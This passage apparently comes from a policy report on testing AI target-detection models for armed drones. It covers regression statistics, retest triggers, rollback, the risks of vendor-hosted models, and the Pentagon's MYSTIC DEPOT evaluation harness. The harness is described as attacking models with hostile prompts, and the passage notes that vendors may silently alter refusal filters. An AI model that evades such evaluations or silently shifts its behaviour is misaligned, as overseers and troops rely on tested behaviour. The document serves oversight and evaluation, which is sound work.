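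The gain in recall may also be due to chance. Suppose the regression set has 1,000 armoured vehicles. The new version finds 25 that the old one missed but misses 15 that the old one found, a net gain of ten. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15 percent of the time.

The Pentagon's test policies are not well suited to frequent updates. In December 2025, GAO found that they were only partly consistent with leading practices for product development, which include testing in repeated rounds and collecting user feedback in each one.

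### When to retest and when to go back

The AI manual tells the programme manager to set criteria that will trigger a new operational test after fielding, but leaves the criteria to the programme. It gives new sensors, new data and new data feeds as examples of changes that require testers to measure effectiveness again, along with changing threats. For the drone, the criteria might look like this:

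| Change | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| New weights, with the same targets and conditions | Regression and independent test sets on the drone's processor, then a few flights |
| New camera or processor | Comparison of the old and new equipment, then flights in the hardest conditions |
| New region, season or enemy camouflage | New video, then flights in those conditions |
| New type of target or a rewritten prompt | New pass marks and test data, then missions with operators |
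| Permission to attack without an operator's approval | A full new operational test |

Small updates can add up to a large change without triggering any of these checks but the first. If ten updates each lower recall by half a percentage point, recall falls from 95 to 90 percent, though no single update looks serious. Testers can catch this by comparing every update with the version that passed the last operational test, as well as with the version it replaces.

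The unit needs a way to undo an update that goes wrong. The manual tells test organisations to support automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The programme should store all the software and settings that passed the test, not just the old weights, because the old model may not work properly with a new tracker or score threshold. It should also practise reinstalling the full set on a drone. It could send each update to a few drones first, so that a bad version does less damage before someone notices.

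If the programme retrained the detector because the enemy had adopted new nets, returning to the earlier version may save ambulances but miss more tanks. In that case, video without the model's boxes may be safer, and the trial should include some missions flown that way.

### When the vendor controls the model

These checks are much easier if the military has its own copy of the model. If a vision-language model runs on the vendor's servers, testers can't fingerprint its weights or save the version that passed. Once the vendor retires that version, the unit can't go back to it. The vendor can also change the software around the model, such as the filters that determine which requests it refuses, without renaming the model. Even an announced update can change a model's behaviour greatly, as Vals AI found when it compared two versions of Claude.

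Vendor hosting also makes regression testing harder. Testers who want to keep their images secret should send each one to the vendor's servers only once, but a regression test reuses the same images. They could reuse one set to look for changes and keep a separate supply of new images to measure accuracy. Supplying the new images means filming new vehicles for every important update.

Testers can check for an unannounced change by sending the same few images every day and comparing the answers. This check is less sensitive when answers to the same image vary randomly. Suppose the tested version marks a certain truck in 90 percent of attempts and its replacement does so in 70 percent. In 50 attempts, the average number of marks falls from 45 to 35, which testers would probably notice. In ten attempts, it falls from nine to seven, a difference that chance could easily produce.

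The Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models makes operational testing even harder. If a test takes 90 days and the vendor releases a new version every month, the programme can either keep the unit on the tested version or field a newer one with much weaker evidence of how it performs.

In a 2026 review of how federal agencies buy AI, GAO says that agencies have long had difficulty monitoring performance and getting the data rights they need. It adds that, with AI, vendors may train models on flawed data and a model's performance may degrade over time.

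A contract can require the vendor to install a fixed copy of the model on government computers, or at least to keep the tested version available and get approval before changing it. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 already bars unapproved changes to AI systems that the military depends on. But requiring approval protects troops only if the military has the people and time to test proposed changes.

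### The Defense Innovation Unit's evaluation system

Automation can make frequent retesting cheaper, and the AI manual tells test organisations to use as much of it as possible. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an automated evaluation system called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the government wanted benchmarks for its own tasks and a "harness" to run them.

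A harness is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, scores the answers and reports the results. The requested harness would work on classified and isolated networks as well as ordinary ones, load new models automatically and continue monitoring them. It would also simulate failing communications and attack the models with hostile prompts. The request covered any AI system, not specifically weapons or vehicle detection.

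The Defense News correspondent Michael Peck reports that the unit wanted to assess new models "as they are released" and to give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". A harness that favored no architecture could run a narrow detector and a general-purpose vision-language model on the same drone video. Testers could then easily find out which was the better choice, a comparison that the current rules don't require.

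Companies had until 24 March to respond. Both press accounts predate that deadline, and it is unclear whether the unit has since chosen a supplier or tested any models this way.

Buying a harness also wouldn't require anyone to act on its results. Before the request, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* had argued that the department lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. It proposed a benchmarking hub led by the Defense Innovation Unit and the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. The benchmarks would become enforceable only if the department also required models to pass them before purchase or deployment.

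For the drone, such a system would be most useful for regression tests. At one second per image, it could run 10,000 images through a new version in under three hours, and it would probably catch the ambulance fault if the set contained a few hundred ambulances. Testers could reject that update the same day without using range time.

Passing the harness couldn't show that a version was ready for combat. Tests on recorded images don't reveal that the drone's processor slows down in the heat, or that the weapon follows the wrong vehicle after two vehicles cross paths. They also don't include an opponent who notices which nets work and uses more of them the next day. Testers still need flights and an opposing force to find these problems.

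It also could not replace trials with ordinary soldiers. The request calls for comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, which is more than most benchmarks measure. But DefenseScoop describes this part as a set of interfaces for subject-matter experts to review workload, usability and mission performance. An expert at a desk is likely to notice errors that a tired operator would miss after a night on the bridge.
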